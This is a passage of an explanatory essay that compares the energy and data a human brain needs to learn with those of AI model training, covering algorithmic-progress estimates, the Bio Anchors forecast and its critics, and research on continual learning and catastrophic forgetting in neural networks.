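Altman's appeal to evolution has some basis in biology. A newborn's brain is already organised, and many animals can do complicated things with little practice. The Transmitter, a neuroscience publication, describes the genome as a "bottleneck" through which animals inherit compact solutions produced by evolution. A model that starts with random parameters has to learn everything from its data.

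How much energy this adds to a childhood depends on how one divides it. If 100 billion people have lived for an average of 30 years each, their brains have used about 530 million GWh, as much as 1.7 million training runs like Grok 4's. If one person is assigned the whole total, it far exceeds the energy used to train any model. If it is shared among the 8 billion people now alive, each person's share is about 66 MWh, or a five-thousandth of the energy used to train Grok 4. Including the animals that came before people would raise both figures enormously.

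Evolution is also a doubtful parallel to training. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth two bits, or some 750 megabytes. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the brain's synapses hold 59 to 590 terabytes, at least about 79,000 times as much. The genome therefore can't list the strength of each synapse, as a file lists a model's parameters, and can only supply rules for how the brain grows and learns. The closer parallel in AI is the long search for good network designs and training methods, which is also excluded from the energy figure for a final training run.

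Language models depend on evolution too, because people wrote the text they learn from and designed their chips and programs. If the history of the species counts as part of a person's learning, it should also count as part of a model's training, and including it then favours neither side.

### One training run, many users

The other argument for Altman's view is much stronger. Every child has to learn from scratch because a person cannot pass on a trained brain, whereas a model's parameters can be copied exactly, so the energy used to train it can be divided among all its users. If a model took E watt-hours to train and has N users, each user's share is E/N. This table applies the formula to Grok 4's 310 GWh, and then to four times that figure to allow roughly for experiments.

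| Users | Share of the final run | Share with experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.31 kWh | 1.24 kWh |
| 10 million | 31 kWh | 124 kWh |
| 89,000 | 3.5 MWh | 14 MWh |

Ostrovsky puts ChatGPT's weekly users at roughly 1 billion in June 2026. If a model with that many users took as much energy to train as Grok 4, each user's share of the energy for the final training run would equal what a brain uses in about 16 hours. If each user sent ten prompts a day for a year, training would add 0.085 watt-hours per prompt, or 0.34 with experiments included. The higher figure is comparable to the 0.24 watt-hours Google reports for answering a median prompt. Ostrovsky estimates 0.6 watt-hours for a 100-word message to a free chatbot, including a share of the model's development.

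With 89,000 users, each user's share of the training energy equals what a brain uses over a 20-year childhood. It is fairer to divide the energy by the work done, because a user who asks a few questions gets less from the model than an employer gets from an educated adult. Someone who works 1,700 hours a year for 40 years works 68,000 hours. Spread over those hours, the 3.5 MWh the brain uses in childhood comes to 51 watt-hours per hour of work, in addition to the 20 it uses while working. For its training energy per hour of work to be as low, the model would have to do about 6 billion hours of human work before its developer replaced it. That is six hours for each of a billion users, or 24 hours if the energy used for experiments is included. With a million users, it is 6,000 hours each, or three and a half years of full-time work, and few models stay in use that long.

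Whether sharing a trained model among many users makes up for the energy used to train it depends on how many people use it and for how long. Developers replace their models often, and training each new one takes a lot of energy, while an adult keeps learning for decades on the same 20 watts.

### Why brains learn on so little energy

In *Current Biology*, Toyoizumi and colleagues argue that brains learn and adapt over a lifetime on orders of magnitude less energy than large AI models need. This is clearly true of a single brain and a single leading model. A brain running at 20 watts uses 14 MWh over 80 years, and training Grok 4 took 22,000 times as much. The argument is about how efficiently a system learns, which is separate from how many people share the trained model.

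They look for the explanation in three kinds of constraint on the brain: its architecture, its signalling and how it learns. Olin-Ammentorp gives examples of each. The architecture keeps memory and processing together. Signals are sparse. An average neuron receives about 4,200 inputs a second but fires only once every 1.4 seconds. When a person learns something, mostly only the brain regions involved in the experience change. The standard method for training a language model instead repeatedly calculates a correction for every parameter, across all the data. Researchers have tried many alternatives, but none yet updates a large model selectively and still trains it well.

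*Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* adds an example from the brain's wiring, which makes heavy use of loops. Loops let a network carry information forward in time. Engineers have mostly avoided them in large language models, partly because they lack an efficient way to work out which connection caused an error and at what earlier moment.

Toyoizumi and colleagues also suggest that brains may need little extra energy for active tasks because they make good use of background processes that resemble rest, which would explain why the brain's energy use is so steady. Sleep, during which people consolidate what they have learned, may be one of these processes. If so, part of the brain's baseline energy use supports learning, and an estimate of the energy a child uses to learn should count the full 20 watts. This is a hypothesis, and steady energy use could have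 other causes, such as a blood supply that cannot vary much.

### Words heard and words read

Much of the difference in training energy comes from how much data a model needs. Agoston (2024), in *Of artificial intelligence, machine learning, and the human brain*, repeats an estimate that a child learns to speak from 3,000 times fewer words than a language model, and describes a model trained on over 3 billion words. Together, these figures imply that a child learns from about a million words, or 83 hours of speech at 200 words a minute, which seems far too little.

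A rough calculation gives a more believable number. A child who hears two hours of speech a day at that speed hears 24,000 words a day, or about 175 million by the age of 20. Three billion is only 17 times as many, but models have since grown. According to The Transmitter, models such as GPT-4 were trained on dozens of terabytes of text. At about six bytes per English word, 30 terabytes hold 5 trillion words, nearly 30,000 times as many as the child hears by 20.

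Children also learn from much more than words. If each of the million fibres in an optic nerve carries one byte a second, a five-year-old who is awake for 16 hours a day has received about 100 terabytes through each eye, more than the model's 30 terabytes of text. But most of what the eye takes in repeats from one second to the next, and blind children learn to speak without any of it. The quality of a child's experience may matter more than the amount. A child can point at things, ask questions and notice at once when someone misunderstands, whereas a model in the main stage of training only predicts text that already exists.

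The model also learns more, including dozens of languages, law, chemistry and programming, so the ratio of words overstates how much worse it is at learning any one of them. But no known method gives a model an adult's command of language and general knowledge from 175 million words.

Such a method would greatly change the energy comparison. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, about as many as Kimi K3 uses for each token, one training pass through 175 million words (some 230 million tokens) would take 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP. At the efficiency of Grok 4's training, that would use about 87 kilowatt-hours, a fortieth of what a brain uses in 20 years. The method would probably have to do more work on each word, but on existing chips it could make 40 such passes before using as much energy as the brain.

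## Whether better algorithms can replace brain-scale hardware

A method that could teach a model from 175 million words would be a large step in algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If the computing needed keeps falling, AI hardware may never have to reach the brain's level, because existing machines would be enough.

Researchers combine hardware and software improvements in a measure called effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If new algorithms get the same result with a third of the compute, a training run of 10^26 FLOP using them is equivalent to one of 3 × 10^26 FLOP using the old ones.

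Suppose the available hardware falls short of a requirement by a factor S, and algorithms become g times as efficient each year. With no change in the hardware, the gap closes after

t = ln S / ln g years.

If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, they would close a thousandfold shortfall in computing power in 6.3 years. A sixfold yearly gain would close it in 3.9 years, and a 1.3-fold gain in 26. The same calculation applies to energy. Training Grok 4 used 56,000 times as much energy as a brain uses in 32 years. With unchanged chips, algorithms would close that gap in about ten years at a threefold yearly gain, or about six at a sixfold one.

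These calculations assume that the rate stays constant over time and across small and large training runs. The measured rates also mostly describe training, whereas Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s covers only running a finished system. Some forecasts connect the two by using the brain's figure to estimate how much training a human-level system would need.

### How researchers measure the gains

The most direct way to measure algorithmic progress is to train old and new networks to the same standard and count the operations. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this with image classifiers, using the accuracy of AlexNet, the leading network of 2012, as the standard. By 2019 a newer network could reach it with 1/44 of the computing, which means the requirement halved every 16 months. Some of the gain came from fewer passes through the training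 images and some from less computing per pass. Small choices affect the result. For example, the gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold if AlexNet's developers had stopped training after 62 passes.

The choice of performance standard has a larger effect on how important algorithms appear. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that an early network can reach an easy standard with a little more computing power, which makes algorithms look unimportant. To reach a hard standard, an early network might need an almost unlimited amount, so nearly all the improvement seems to come from algorithms.

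Retraining a decade of language models would be very expensive, so later studies infer the gains from published results. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 that researchers had tested on predicting text. They fitted an equation in which a model's error falls as it gets more parameters (N) and more training data (D), and in which each parameter and each piece of data becomes more useful every year:

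error = A/(N·e^(at))^α + B/(D·e^(bt))^β.

Here t is the number of years since the starting date, a and b are the yearly rates of improvement, and A, B, α and β are constants. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so effective compute grows at the rate a + b. The fit implies that the compute needed to reach a given error halves about every eight months (95% confidence interval about 5 to 14 months), a gain of nearly 3x a year.

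The effects of better algorithms and more hardware are hard to separate with this method, because developers usually introduced new algorithms and larger training runs together. The method also assumes that every developer's software was equally good at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the estimate much too high or too low.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced text prediction with a broader measure of ability. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to place all the models on one scale of capability, C, and all the benchmarks on the same scale of difficulty. They then assumed that

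C = k ln F + b,

where F is the training compute, k is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, since the models in each generation share the same data and methods. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

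The result is very sensitive to k because the calculation divides by it. The first two LLaMA generations imply gains of 5x and 4x a year. LLaMA 3.1 implies 20x because its k is lower, so extra compute accounts for less of the observed progress and algorithms must account for more. Including statistical uncertainty, the range is 1x (no progress) to 50x. The central estimate implies that capability would rise by about 0.3 points a year with no growth in training compute, just over half the actual rate of 0.55.

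The highest estimates measure how quickly developers catch up with a level of ability that others have already reached. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses models from 2023 to 2025. For each level on a combined index of ten benchmarks, it tracks the least training compute that any model had needed to reach that level. This minimum fell by a median of 16-fold a year across levels, and by roughly 60-fold a year on a weighted average.

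The results for single levels ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year, and some were based on only two or three models. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a reader objected that the result depended on two models with unusually wasteful training, Grok 3 and the largest LLaMA 3.1. Without them, the median stayed at 16 and the average fell to 44. The author expected 20-fold progress the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

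| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Years to close a thousandfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | Image classification, 2012–2019 | 1.7x | 13 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Predicting text, 2012–2023 | 3x | 6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 38 benchmarks | 6x | 3.9 |
| MIRI, median | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16x | 2.5 |
| MIRI, weighted average | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 60x | 1.7 |

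Catching up is easier than reaching a new level first, because developers know that the goal is possible and can train a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. But someone has to train the larger model first, and estimates of the smaller model's compute usually leave that out. The catch-up rates therefore show how soon an existing ability can be reproduced with much less compute, but are a poor guide to how soon a new one will appear on limited hardware.

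Epoch AI's essay gives a rough guess of 10x a year for the overall rate, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x, including developers' improvements to models after their main training. It attributes much of this to better data, such as carefully filtered text and text generated by other models. The available data do not justify a more exact figure, but a gain of several times a year seems likely because quite different methods point to it.

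### Gains that appear only at large scale

A rate of 10x a year implies a millionfold gain in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, two language models with fairly similar designs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of such gains by removing improvements from a small modern model and measuring how much more computing it then needed. Most of the improvements they tested gave less than a twofold gain. All of them together gave a 7.9x gain over an LSTM, an older type of language network. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7x, so some of the improvements overlap.

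They then trained models of several sizes and found that the transformer, the 2017 design behind most current language models, had a larger advantage over the LSTM as the amount of training grew. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level.

Extending these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the paper's figure for a notable training run in 2023, gives a total gain of 3,360x since 2012. The switch from LSTMs to early transformers accounts for 352x. Another 3.7x comes from a better balance between model size and data, after researchers found in 2022 that developers had been making models too large for the amount of training text. The remaining changes contribute 2.6x. The first two gains, which depend on the size of the run, make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the gain over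 roughly a decade might be only 20x, less than the 32x that Moore's law (a doubling of chip performance every two years) would give in ten years.

If this is right, better algorithms help large computers much more than small ones. The estimate that developers could soon train a model like Grok 4 on a brain's energy would then be too optimistic, because the gain from better algorithms would be smaller in a smaller training run. Ho and colleagues gave a similar warning in 2024. Their fitted rate implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, but they saw no gain of even 10,000-fold in their data, and they found no compelling evidence that very small models could match much larger ones.

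The measured rate of efficiency gains also depends on the reference point. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers. Compared with LSTMs of the same compute, the series becomes 63% more efficient each year. It is always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so a developer who already uses those sees no yearly gain.

The evidence for this is still thin. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the result for 2023 comes from extrapolating the trends across several powers of ten. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the estimated difference in scaling by 25% either way, the two large improvements still accounted for most of the total, but the total itself could change a lot. They also did no experiments on data quality. Epoch AI points out that models improved in 2025 without much growth in training compute,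 which is easier to explain by better data than by larger training runs.

### A forecast built on the brain

The best-known attempt to combine estimates of the brain's computing power with algorithmic progress is Cotra's 2020 forecast, usually called Bio Anchors. Cotra estimated how much computing it would take, with the algorithms of 2020, to train "transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. She then estimated when a developer could afford that much computing.

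The brain's computing power enters most of Cotra's six estimates, including the lifetime anchor. CeSIA reports that she gave 65% of the weight to three neural-network anchors, which assume a model of a certain size. Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, writes in his summary, *Forecasting transformative AI*, that Cotra started from Carlsmith's work and made the model ten times as big as a brain, in case artificial networks are less efficient than natural ones. Using Carlsmith's best guess, such a model would need 10^16 FLOP to process each second's worth of human experience. For a language model, a second's worth is about three or four words, which is what a person reads in that time.

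The training compute is then

10^16 FLOP × seconds of experience per attempt × number of attempts.

The number of attempts grows with the size of the model, and Cotra based her estimate of it on how existing networks learn. The length of an attempt is the amount of experience needed to determine whether a change to the model's parameters has helped. If a model needed 10^13 attempts, a figure invented for illustration, training would take 10^29 FLOP if each attempt lasted a second and 10^35 FLOP if each lasted 12 days, or about a million seconds.

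Karnofsky reports that reviewers disputed this part of the forecast more than any other. A long task may consist of short ones. For example, a model that learns to write a good next sentence can produce an essay by repeating that step, so it might never need to practise on whole essays.

In 2021 the training that Cotra described would have cost around a million trillion dollars. She projected how fast chips would get cheaper, spending would grow and algorithms would improve, to estimate when the training would become affordable. Karnofsky gives the resulting probabilities as more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* gives slightly earlier dates, with 50% by 2052.

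### What the forecast got wrong

Alexander returned to the subject in 2026 with *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, which argues that a date in the 2050s no longer looks plausible and that the main error was in the estimate of algorithmic progress. His figures come from John Crox's 2025 review of Tom Davidson's later version of the model. In this table, the expected growth in physical compute is the expected total divided by the expected gain from algorithms.

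| Growth per year | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | about 2.8x | 3.6x |
| Efficiency of algorithms | about 1.3x | 3.0x |
| Effective compute | 3.6x | 10.7x |

Effective compute grew 10.7x a year instead of the expected 3.6x. Over five years, that difference compounds to about 230 times more effective compute than expected. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the error. The rest comes from physical compute, mostly because developers also made training runs longer.

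Cotra took her estimate mainly from Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers. She then lowered it, because researchers could work directly on improving a benchmark score but not on an ability that no machine yet had. Transformative AI might also require progress on several separate problems, such as vision, language and movement. A yearly gain of 1.3x means the requirement halves about every 32 months, twice as long as in the image study. She wrote that she had spent less time on this part than on any other. At the time, the blogger nostalgebraist warned that the estimate rested on one paper about image classifiers.

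Alexander estimates that effective compute had to grow by a factor of about 10^12 to reach the forecast's target. GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP to train, so the target was around 10^35 FLOP. At a steady 3.6x a year from 2020, that growth takes about 22 years and reaches the target in 2042. Cotra's median was later still, partly because spending on AI cannot grow faster than the economy forever. At 10.7x a year, the same growth takes under 12 years and reaches the target around 2032. Crox's recalculation of Davidson's model gives 2030.

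The estimate of the brain's computing power affects these dates less than the growth rate does. If a brain needs a hundred times more computing than Cotra assumed, and the number of training attempts grows in proportion to the model's size, the target rises 10,000-fold. That adds about seven years at a growth rate of 3.6x a year, or four at 10.7x. Correcting the growth rate alone moves the date by ten years.

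The rate of algorithmic progress is still the least well-supported estimate in the calculation. If it is 10x a year, Epoch AI's best guess, and physical compute grows 3.6x a year, effective compute grows 36x a year and reaches the target around 2028. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of the gain in algorithms comes from growth in physical compute, so the two would slow together. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, criticised the forecast for giving such quantities single values instead of ranges, which made the result look more certain than it was.

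Alexander also judges the forecast largely by how far other people's forecasts have moved. The growth rates are measurements, but the target of 10^35 FLOP is still a guess, and many other combinations of target and rate would also give an arrival around 2030.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, rejected the whole approach in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. The essay is a series of invented conversations, and in the first, Moravec predicts in 1988 that strong AI will arrive around 2010. Yudkowsky argued that the amount of computing a brain uses says very little about when people will build a machine that thinks as well. The machine would work differently, and how much computing it needed would depend on methods that nobody had yet invented. He compared such inventions to the aeroplane, which nobody could build in 1900 at any price but many people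 could build in 1920. He also thought Cotra's dates were too late, because if existing methods would succeed only in the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first.

Karnofsky defended Bio Anchors as a way to set bounds on when transformative AI will arrive. He argued that it estimates when developers could afford to build such AI by brute force, and that a cleverer method would only bring the date forward. Yudkowsky argued in the essay that ignorance can also push the date back, since developers could have enough computing power and still not know what program to run.

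Alexander thinks events have supported Cotra's method more than this objection. No new approach has replaced large neural networks, and their abilities have grown fairly steadily with effective compute. The main surprise came in 2024 with reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. He considers that change too small to explain the error in Cotra's forecast, but concedes that Yudkowsky was right to expect an earlier date.

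A 2026 reply to Alexander's essay argues that reasoning models are the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. Successive GPT models had each used about a hundred times the training compute of the one before, but GPT-5 probably used at most about ten times as much as GPT-4. Much of its improvement came from using more computing for each answer, which Cotra's forecast didn't track. The reply also objects to averaging the six anchors. Averaging helps when several noisy methods measure the same thing, but it can't fix estimates that are unrelated to the answer. One anchor counts the computing done by the nervous systems of all animals during evolution, and over 90% of that total comes from tiny worms called nematodes.

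Anson Ho and Arden Berg, cited by Gundlach and colleagues, estimate that early reasoning methods were equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute. That is about two years of progress at 3x a year, and one of the forecast's twelve powers of ten. Alexander is therefore probably right that reasoning models don't explain most of the error. This does not answer Yudkowsky's more basic complaint, because a forecast can be accurate about effective compute without a good justification for its target.

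### Limits of the argument

The argument that better algorithms can replace hardware is strongest for abilities that machines already have, because researchers can measure how much less computing a model now needs to label a photograph or predict a sentence. For an ability that no machine has, researchers have no starting figure to divide by three each year, and existing algorithms might never achieve it, however much computing they use.

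The rate for one task may also be wrong for another. In vision, efficiency has improved by about 2.5x a year. Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model* separately adjusts for the possibility that progress towards transformative AI is faster or slower. Cotra lowered her rate for the same reason, and it ended up too low for language models. But developers also tune models to do well on benchmarks, so higher scores may not carry over to real work. Epoch AI thinks this should make people only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, because models generalise to some extent.

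Some algorithms eventually reach a limit. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, studied more than a hundred families of algorithms across computer science. In the 1970s, researchers found improvements for 34% of the families then known. That share fell in later decades, perhaps partly because some algorithms had already reached their theoretical best. Nobody knows how little computing could support human-level thought, so nobody can say how much further the present trend can go.

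Finding better algorithms also takes computing power. Alex Paino, who worked on training OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas that help a small model do nothing for a large one. Other ideas may help only at full size, so a laboratory without large machines could miss them. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on energy or chips could slow progress in algorithms as well as in hardware.

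Some researchers expect AI systems to get past this limit by doing the research themselves. In the usual model, described in Epoch AI's essay, doubling all the research ever done multiplies efficiency by 2^r. Progress then speeds up on its own if r is above 1 and fades if r is below 1. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, and they may be too high because they tend to credit researchers with gains that could have come from larger training runs. The essay suggests that computing is probably a strong bottleneck, but that automated researchers might find improvements that work at any scale, or that better training data might be enough.

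So far, developers have used better algorithms to do more with larger machines. Between 2014 and 2023, the efficiency of language-model training rose perhaps 22,000-fold, and the physical compute used in training runs grew about a millionfold. Ho and colleagues' 2024 analysis attributes 60–95% of the improvement in text prediction to the growth in models and data, and 5–40% to algorithms. Developers could have matched the abilities of 2014 models with far less hardware, but they were competing to build better ones, and more efficient algorithms made each additional chip worth more to them.

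Some of the computation saved in training is needed again when the model is used. Reasoning models reach a given score with less training, but they generate many more tokens for each answer. A company that serves a billion users may therefore need more chips in total, even though it can train the model on fewer.

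## Self-organisation and lifelong learning

One objection to comparing computers with brains concerns how they develop and learn rather than how much computing they do. A brain builds its own wiring from a small genome and from experience, and keeps changing it during use to adapt to the world. A factory makes a chip to a finished plan, and the chip then usually runs a model whose weights, or parameters, stay fixed until engineers retrain it.

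The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own* describes a March 2026 paper by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik, which argues that people do the hard part of learning for today's AI. Experts collect the data, design the training and rebuild the model when it fails in a new situation. A toddler, by contrast, switches between watching others and trying things out, and decides what deserves attention. The three researchers want AI systems to have a controller that manages their learning in a similar way.

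### How a brain changes itself

*Learning Principles for Overcoming Non-ideal Factors in Brain* (Feng and Du, 2026) summarises the usual account of how synapses change during learning. When two connected neurons are repeatedly active together, the synapse between them gets stronger. Synapses that are rarely used get weaker, and the brain eventually removes some of them, a process called pruning.

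Strengthening alone would be unstable, because a stronger synapse makes the receiving neuron fire more, which strengthens the synapse again. Homeostatic regulation counteracts this by weakening a neuron's synapses when it is too active and strengthening them when it is too quiet. If the neuron changes all its synapses by the same factor, it preserves their relative strengths, which store what it has learned.

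Each of these processes can work with information available at the synapse or the cell, without a central controller. But this local information does not identify which of trillions of synapses caused a success or failure. Feng and Du suggest that the brain partly solves this problem with chemicals such as dopamine, which broadcast a general reward signal. They also describe imaging studies in mice in which different branches of the same neuron followed different learning rules, so engineers have no single rule to copy.

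### What a small genome can specify

The genome supplies the starting point for this learning, but it is too small to list the brain's synapses. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, calculated that specifying the target of one synapse among 10^11 neurons takes log2(10^11), or about 37 bits. Listing the targets of all 10^14 synapses would therefore take 3.7 × 10^15 bits, about 600,000 times what the human genome can hold.

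The genome of the worm *C. elegans* is large enough to specify every connection between its 302 neurons. A table of all possible connections takes about 90,000 bits, and the genome can hold up to 200 million. The wiring is nearly the same from one worm to the next. In mammals, the genome can contain wiring rules that are much shorter than a full table of connections. For example, a rule that connects each neuron to its four nearest neighbours produces a grid of any size. Real neurons also find their targets by chemical markers on other cells, and many brain regions repeat the same small circuit.

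Such rules can still produce complex abilities. A colt walks within hours of birth. Deer mice reared by foster mothers of another species dig burrows like those of their biological parents. Zador concludes that animals learn quickly mainly because evolution has prepared their wiring for what they need to learn. Rat pups, for example, form a mental map the first time they explore outside the nest. The tendency to make the map is innate, and the map's content depends on where they go.

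Much of the brain's organisation comes from evolution, which weakens the contrast between a brain that organises itself and a machine that people organise. Zador compares the training of an artificial network to evolution and learning combined, and suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name for it as "supervised learning". On that view, a model with fixed weights is more like an insect, whose behaviour is mostly innate, than a child who has stopped learning.

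Zador also argues that only a machine structured like a brain could match the human mix of abilities. He wrote in 2019 that artificial networks could not approach a four-year-old in language or reasoning. Language models now write fluently and produce working software without brain-like wiring, which counts against this conclusion but does not affect his argument about the genome.

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues tested whether compact rules can produce a network that works from the start (*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, 2024). They trained a network with about 600,000 weights to recognise handwritten digits, and used a much smaller "genomic" network to generate those weights. Every artificial neuron had a binary label, like the set of markers on a real cell. The genomic network took the labels of two neurons and calculated how strongly to connect them. The researchers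 trained the large network for a few steps, fitted the genomic network to the resulting weights, used it to regenerate the large network, and repeated the cycle.

A genomic network with about 2,000 parameters, a 322-fold compression, produced a digit reader that was 94% accurate before any training of its own, compared with 98% for a fully trained one. At 1,038-fold compression, accuracy was 79%. Shuffling the generated weights reduced accuracy to the 10% expected from guessing, so the genomic network had captured which neurons to connect as well as the general spread of weights. On a harder task with colour photographs, a 92-fold compression gave 76% accuracy before training, compared with 89% after full training.

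The inherited wiring gave the photograph network a head start, but the network learned no faster afterwards. The genome for digits slightly slowed learning to recognise clothes, though genomes for the early layers of the photograph network helped with reading house numbers. The compression is also hundreds of times smaller than the brain's. The experiment shows on a small scale that a short set of rules can encode an ability, and that a program on an ordinary computer can grow the wiring from those rules.

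### Why new training destroys old knowledge

A neural network stores knowledge in weights that many tasks share. If developers train it only on new data, each correction reduces the error on that data, and nothing protects the old knowledge. The network can then suddenly lose almost all of its old knowledge, which is known as catastrophic forgetting. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* says researchers first observed this in tiny networks over 35 years ago and still find it in large language models. *CLaaS* (2026) cites evidence that larger language models forget more.

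People forget too, but usually gradually. One explanation is that the hippocampus and the neocortex learn at different speeds. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, quickly stores new memories in groups of neurons that overlap relatively little. The neocortex changes slowly, and the hippocampus replays recent memories to it during sleep. The brain can therefore record a new event at once without immediately altering the connections that hold older knowledge.

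IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* groups the engineering remedies for forgetting into three kinds: replay, which mixes old or regenerated data into the new training; regularisation, which limits how much the weights that matter for earlier tasks can change; and growing the network when it has to learn something new. A survey, *Beyond Static Models* (2026), considers access to old data during training the most reliable protection. It also finds that changing only a small part of a model consistently reduces forgetting. For a system meant to learn for decades, replay has the drawback that the store of old experience keeps growing.

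### Networks that stop being able to learn

A network can also lose the ability to learn new tasks, whether or not it remembers the old ones. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues demonstrated this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They made a long series of tasks from 1,000 categories, with each task requiring the network to tell two categories apart, such as cats and houses. For each task, the network trained on 600 small images per category and then classified 200 images it had not seen. Later tasks were no harder than earlier ones, so a fall in accuracy meant the network had become worse at learning.

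The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, those trained by backpropagation, the standard method, were at best slightly more accurate than a linear network, which has no hidden layers, and some were less accurate. They eventually failed with every size of correction the researchers tried.

In a second experiment, a network learned to recognise 100 categories of image, adding five at a time while continuing to train on the old ones. Earlier training helped at first but began to hurt after 40 categories. By the end, the network was 5% less accurate than one trained from scratch on all 100. Forgetting cannot explain this, because the network never stopped training on the old categories. A simulated ant-like robot learning to walk improved for about 3 million time steps, then deteriorated sharply. After 20 million, it failed in every attempt, although its surroundings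 had not changed.

Inside these networks, many units had become dormant or duplicated one another. Training starts from random weights, which give the units variety, and long training uses that variety up. The team's remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps adding variety where it does least harm. It gives each unit a usefulness score u and updates it at every step:

u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w|,

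where h is the unit's output and the sum covers the weights w on its outgoing connections. A unit scores low if it is usually silent or if later units pay little attention to it. Now and then, the algorithm takes the lowest-scoring unit, gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the change does not disturb what the network already does. It then spares the new unit for a fixed number of updates, since a unit with no outgoing weights would otherwise be the next to go. In one layer of 512 units, it replaced about one unit every 200 updates.

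With this change, the networks kept learning through the ImageNet tasks, and the loss in the 100-category experiment disappeared. The robot also kept improving when the researchers added a mild penalty on large weights. That penalty alone preserved learning for at least 5,000 ImageNet tasks but worked less well for the robot. Several popular training techniques made the problem worse.

Dohare and colleagues could not test large language models, because a systematic study takes 1,000 to 10,000 times as much computing as training one network. Richard Sutton, one of the team, has since said that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind this algorithm, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He has co-founded a company that works on continual learning. The 2024 experiments tested whether networks could learn new tasks, not whether they retained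 old ones. They do show that loss of plasticity is a fault of the usual training method and that a small change in software can correct it.

### Language models that learn in sequence

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the strongest results on lifelong learning in language models. One model serves as both student and teacher, with a worked example added to its prompt when it acts as teacher. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities for each token towards the teacher's. Because the two differ only in their prompts, the teacher's answers stay close to what the student would have written anyway, so the corrections disturb less of what the model has already learned.

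A model with 7 billion parameters learned to answer science questions, then to use software tools, then to reason about medical cases, and kept each skill while it learned the next. With ordinary fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy examples directly, performance on each skill fell as soon as training on the next began. In a separate test, the model had to learn the facts in articles about natural disasters of 2025, which happened after its original training. Some questions were directly about those facts, and others required knowing them but didn't mention them.

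| How the model got the new facts | Direct questions fully correct | Indirect questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Weights unchanged, right article always in the prompt | 91% | 100% |

Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computing as fine-tuning, and the model still lost some of its earlier abilities. The test also covered a sequence of only three skills, far fewer than a person learns in a lifetime or the thousands of tasks Dohare and colleagues used.

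A longer series gives a less encouraging result. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, trained a small model on twenty invented facts, one at a time, such as a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. They then asked questions that required using the first nineteen. The model answered 1% correctly when training had repeated each fact in two fixed formats, and 46% when it had used 24 varied examples per fact. Versions of self-distillation in which the student learned from its own answers reached only 27–31%, below fine-tuning on varied examples.

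The two studies may disagree about self-distillation because Shenfeld and colleagues taught all the disaster facts together, while O'Neill and colleagues changed the weights separately for each fact, which is closer to how a person meets new information. Retention depended most on how the researchers taught later facts. The model retained 44–48% after varied later examples and 8–9% after repetitive ones, however it had learned the original fact. Later training also impaired recall of facts more than it erased them. When the model failed every question about a fact taught by repetition, a plain statement of that fact typically kept 69% of the increase in probability it had gained from training.

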